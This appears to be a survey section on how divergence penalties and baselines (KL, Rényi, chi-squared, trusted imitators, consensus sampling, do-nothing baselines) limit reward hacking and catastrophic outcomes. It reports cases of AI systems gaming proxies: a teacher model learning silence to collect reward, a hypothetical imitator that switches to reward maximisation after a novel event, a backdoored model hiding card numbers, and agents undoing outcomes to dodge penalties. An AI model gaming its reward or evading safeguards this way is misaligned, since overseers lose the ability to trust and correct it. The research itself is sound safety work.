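*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed how training could produce a policy that earns a much higher proxy reward without being more useful, even if its KL divergence from the base model is tiny. The paper treats the proxy reward as the true value of an answer plus a heavy-tailed error, meaning that very large errors are rare but not exponentially rare. For example, suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t² under the base model. A policy can raise that probability to 10/t, which adds about 10 or more to its average reward. If t is a million, only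 one of the policy's answers in 100,000 has an error that large, and the KL divergence is about 0.00015. As t grows, the divergence shrinks towards zero and the gain remains. The policy is no more useful because its answers are almost always the base model's answers.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty enough makes the best policy's true value arbitrarily high. They tested two open reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. The best trick answer they found by searching was so unlikely that using it 1 per cent of the time would add more than 13 units of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The KL penalty therefore leaves the catastrophe possible, but there is little evidence that it has happened in current training.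 The theorem does not rule it out either, because errors in real reward models are probably not independent of quality.

A penalty can also lie between the average and the maximum. The Rényi divergence of order α is

D_α(P ‖ Q) = ln(the sum over all x of P(x)^α × Q(x)^(1−α)) ÷ (α − 1).

As α approaches 1 it becomes the KL divergence, and as α grows without limit it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio, which is what a quantilizer caps. Higher orders react much more strongly to the one-in-a-billion answer:

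| Policy | KL | Rényi, order 2 | Logarithm of the largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer with q = 0.1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Base model with a one-in-a-billion answer raised to 1% | 0.15 | 11.5 | 16.1 |

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved that limiting Rényi divergence keeps the reward finite for a class of heavy-tailed errors where limiting KL divergence does not. The class excludes tails as heavy as 1/t². In the paper's experiments, higher Rényi orders also kept the proxy closer to the true reward.

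*Correlated Proxies* recommends a close relative of order 2, the chi-squared divergence χ², which is the sum of P(x)²/Q(x), minus 1. It applies this to the situations a system reaches as well as to its actions, because one unusual action can lead somewhere the baseline never goes. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the baseline, and measure gains over the baseline in standard deviations. Then

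true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) ÷ r.

The square root limits how much of the proxy gain can come from the part of the proxy unrelated to the true reward. If r is 0.8 and χ² is 1, any proxy gain above 0.6 guarantees a real improvement. Developers need to know r only for the baseline's behaviour, which people can inspect before training. This penalty worked better than the usual KL penalty on actions in four realistic tests, including one with a language model.

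### Imitating someone trustworthy

All these bounds compare a system with the baseline it was given, and for a language model that baseline is a model trained to predict what people write. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed that a system can be close to an imitator without being close to the person imitated. Suppose a trusted engineer never disables an alarm, but an imitator trained on limited data gives disabling it a probability of 0.1 per cent. The imitator is a good one, since the KL divergence from the engineer to the imitator is 0.001. A system that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the engineer, because the system sometimes does what the engineer never would. A quantilizer has the same problem, since it multiplies the imitator's risk, not the engineer's.

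Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives shorter ones more weight. One hypothesis is that people act as they always have until some new kind of event occurs, and from then on do whatever maximises the reward. No past data can refute this. If it takes 50 more bits to write down than the truth, the imitator gives it at least 2⁻⁵⁰ times as much weight as the truth. A system can therefore wait for the event and then maximise reward for as long as it runs, while its total KL divergence from the imitator stays at about 50 bits, or 35 nats. More training data reduces this problem extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

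No real model reasons this way, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment. They trained the language model Mixtral to play a teacher, and rewarded it when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a budget of 20 units of KL divergence per conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. The first few silences used most of the budget, and after them the base model itself was likely to stay silent. Even with a budget of 10, many of the teacher's turns were empty, and GPT-3.5 rated the base model's conversations better about 85 per cent of the time. Developers who track the divergence per word would miss this, because a long conversation spreads a single large departure over many words.

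Cohen and colleagues' remedy is an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it. If three plausible models give an action probabilities of 30, 20 and 0 per cent, the imitator gives it 0. These minimums usually total less than 1, and with the remaining probability the system asks a person for help. When the true model is among the plausible ones, the imitator never overestimates the probability of an action, so a system kept close to the imitator is at least as close to the person. Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a large model.

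Some developers have stopped using a baseline in part of their training. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the dominant method of training models on problems with checkable answers still includes a KL penalty, but some recent work advocates dropping it. *DAPO* (2025) describes a system that drops the penalty because a model learning to reason at length is expected to move far from its starting point. The system scores answers with a fixed rule instead of a learned reward model, which removes one source of error. But a rule that checks only the final answer does not limit what else the model learns to do in reaching it.

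### A baseline from several models

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, do not require anyone to know which model is safe. They assume that at least s of k models are, and extend the method of near access-freeness, which combined two models to prevent copying. The algorithm picks a model at random and draws an answer y from it. It accepts y with probability

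(average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give y) ÷ (average of all k).

The algorithm gives no answer if it rejects R answers in a row. In each round, its chance of producing an answer y is the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to y, which is no more than the average for the s safe models. Over R rounds, the chance of a harmful answer is therefore at most R times the safe models' average. For example, if two of three models each have a one-in-a-million risk of giving a harmful answer and R is 4, the algorithm's risk is at most four in a million, even if someone built the third model to do harm.

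In a test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid a credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would release such a picture a third of the time. The algorithm released none, and with R = 4 it always produced an image. This was an easy case, because the hidden-number source gave its own picture a probability of 1 and the others gave it a probability near 0. With long texts, even safe models may agree so rarely that the algorithm rarely produces an output. The bound covers one prompt at a time, so risk builds up with use. Models trained on similar data may also share the same fault.

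### Doing nothing as a baseline

Work on side effects compares the results of an agent's actions with what would happen if it did nothing. In 2020 Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed penalising an agent for any increase or decrease in its ability to achieve a range of other goals. Breaking a vase reduces the agent's ability to achieve goals that require the vase, so it receives a penalty even if its designers never mentioned vases.

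How "doing nothing" is defined affects what an agent has reason to do. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues described an agent that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. If the agent is penalized for differences from a world in which it never acted, where the vase breaks, it can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward. Krakovna and colleagues proposed comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on.

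*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines how bad an outcome is by comparing its value with that of two worlds, one without the agent and one whose course has nothing to do with what people want, such as a world in a random state. If the first is worth 100 and the second 0, a robot that breaks a vase might bring the value down to 99.9, while an agent that brings it down to 20 has undone most of what people have built. This definition separates accidents from catastrophes without assuming that the AI is malicious. However, it takes the true value of each outcome as given, so it is useful for proving theorems but not for testing a system.

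*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves one such theorem. A sufficiently capable agent that maximises a misspecified reward makes outcomes worse than they are now, unless its designers supply an astronomical amount of information about what they want. With much less information, a suitable reward can still improve outcomes if a limit on KL divergence keeps the agent close enough to a policy that ignores the reward.

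### Systems that exceed their baseline

People are the obvious baseline for work that people can do. For work beyond human ability, a quantilizer has to select plans that people would almost never choose. Suppose a winning line in chess takes 40 moves, and a good player would find each move with probability 1/2. The player would find the whole line about once in a trillion games, so a quantilizer that reliably plays it needs a q of about one in a trillion, which multiplies the bound on harm by a trillion. This hardly matters in chess, but for the bound to be useful for a plan to run a power grid, the human baseline would have to be safer than anything people have ever done. Cohen and colleagues accept a limit of this kind, and say their approach leads to "decently-superhuman performance" and no further.

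The baseline's own risk is also hard to establish. Confirming a one-in-a-million risk takes about three million episodes without a disaster, and no such records exist for tasks nobody has done before.

Developers could instead use each trusted model as the baseline for the next, but the allowed increases in risk would multiply. If each generation may be up to ten times as dangerous as the one before, and the first baseline has a one-in-a-million risk, the bound reaches 100% after six generations and no longer guarantees anything. To reset it, somebody would have to establish by other means that the latest model is safe, which the baseline was supposed to make unnecessary.
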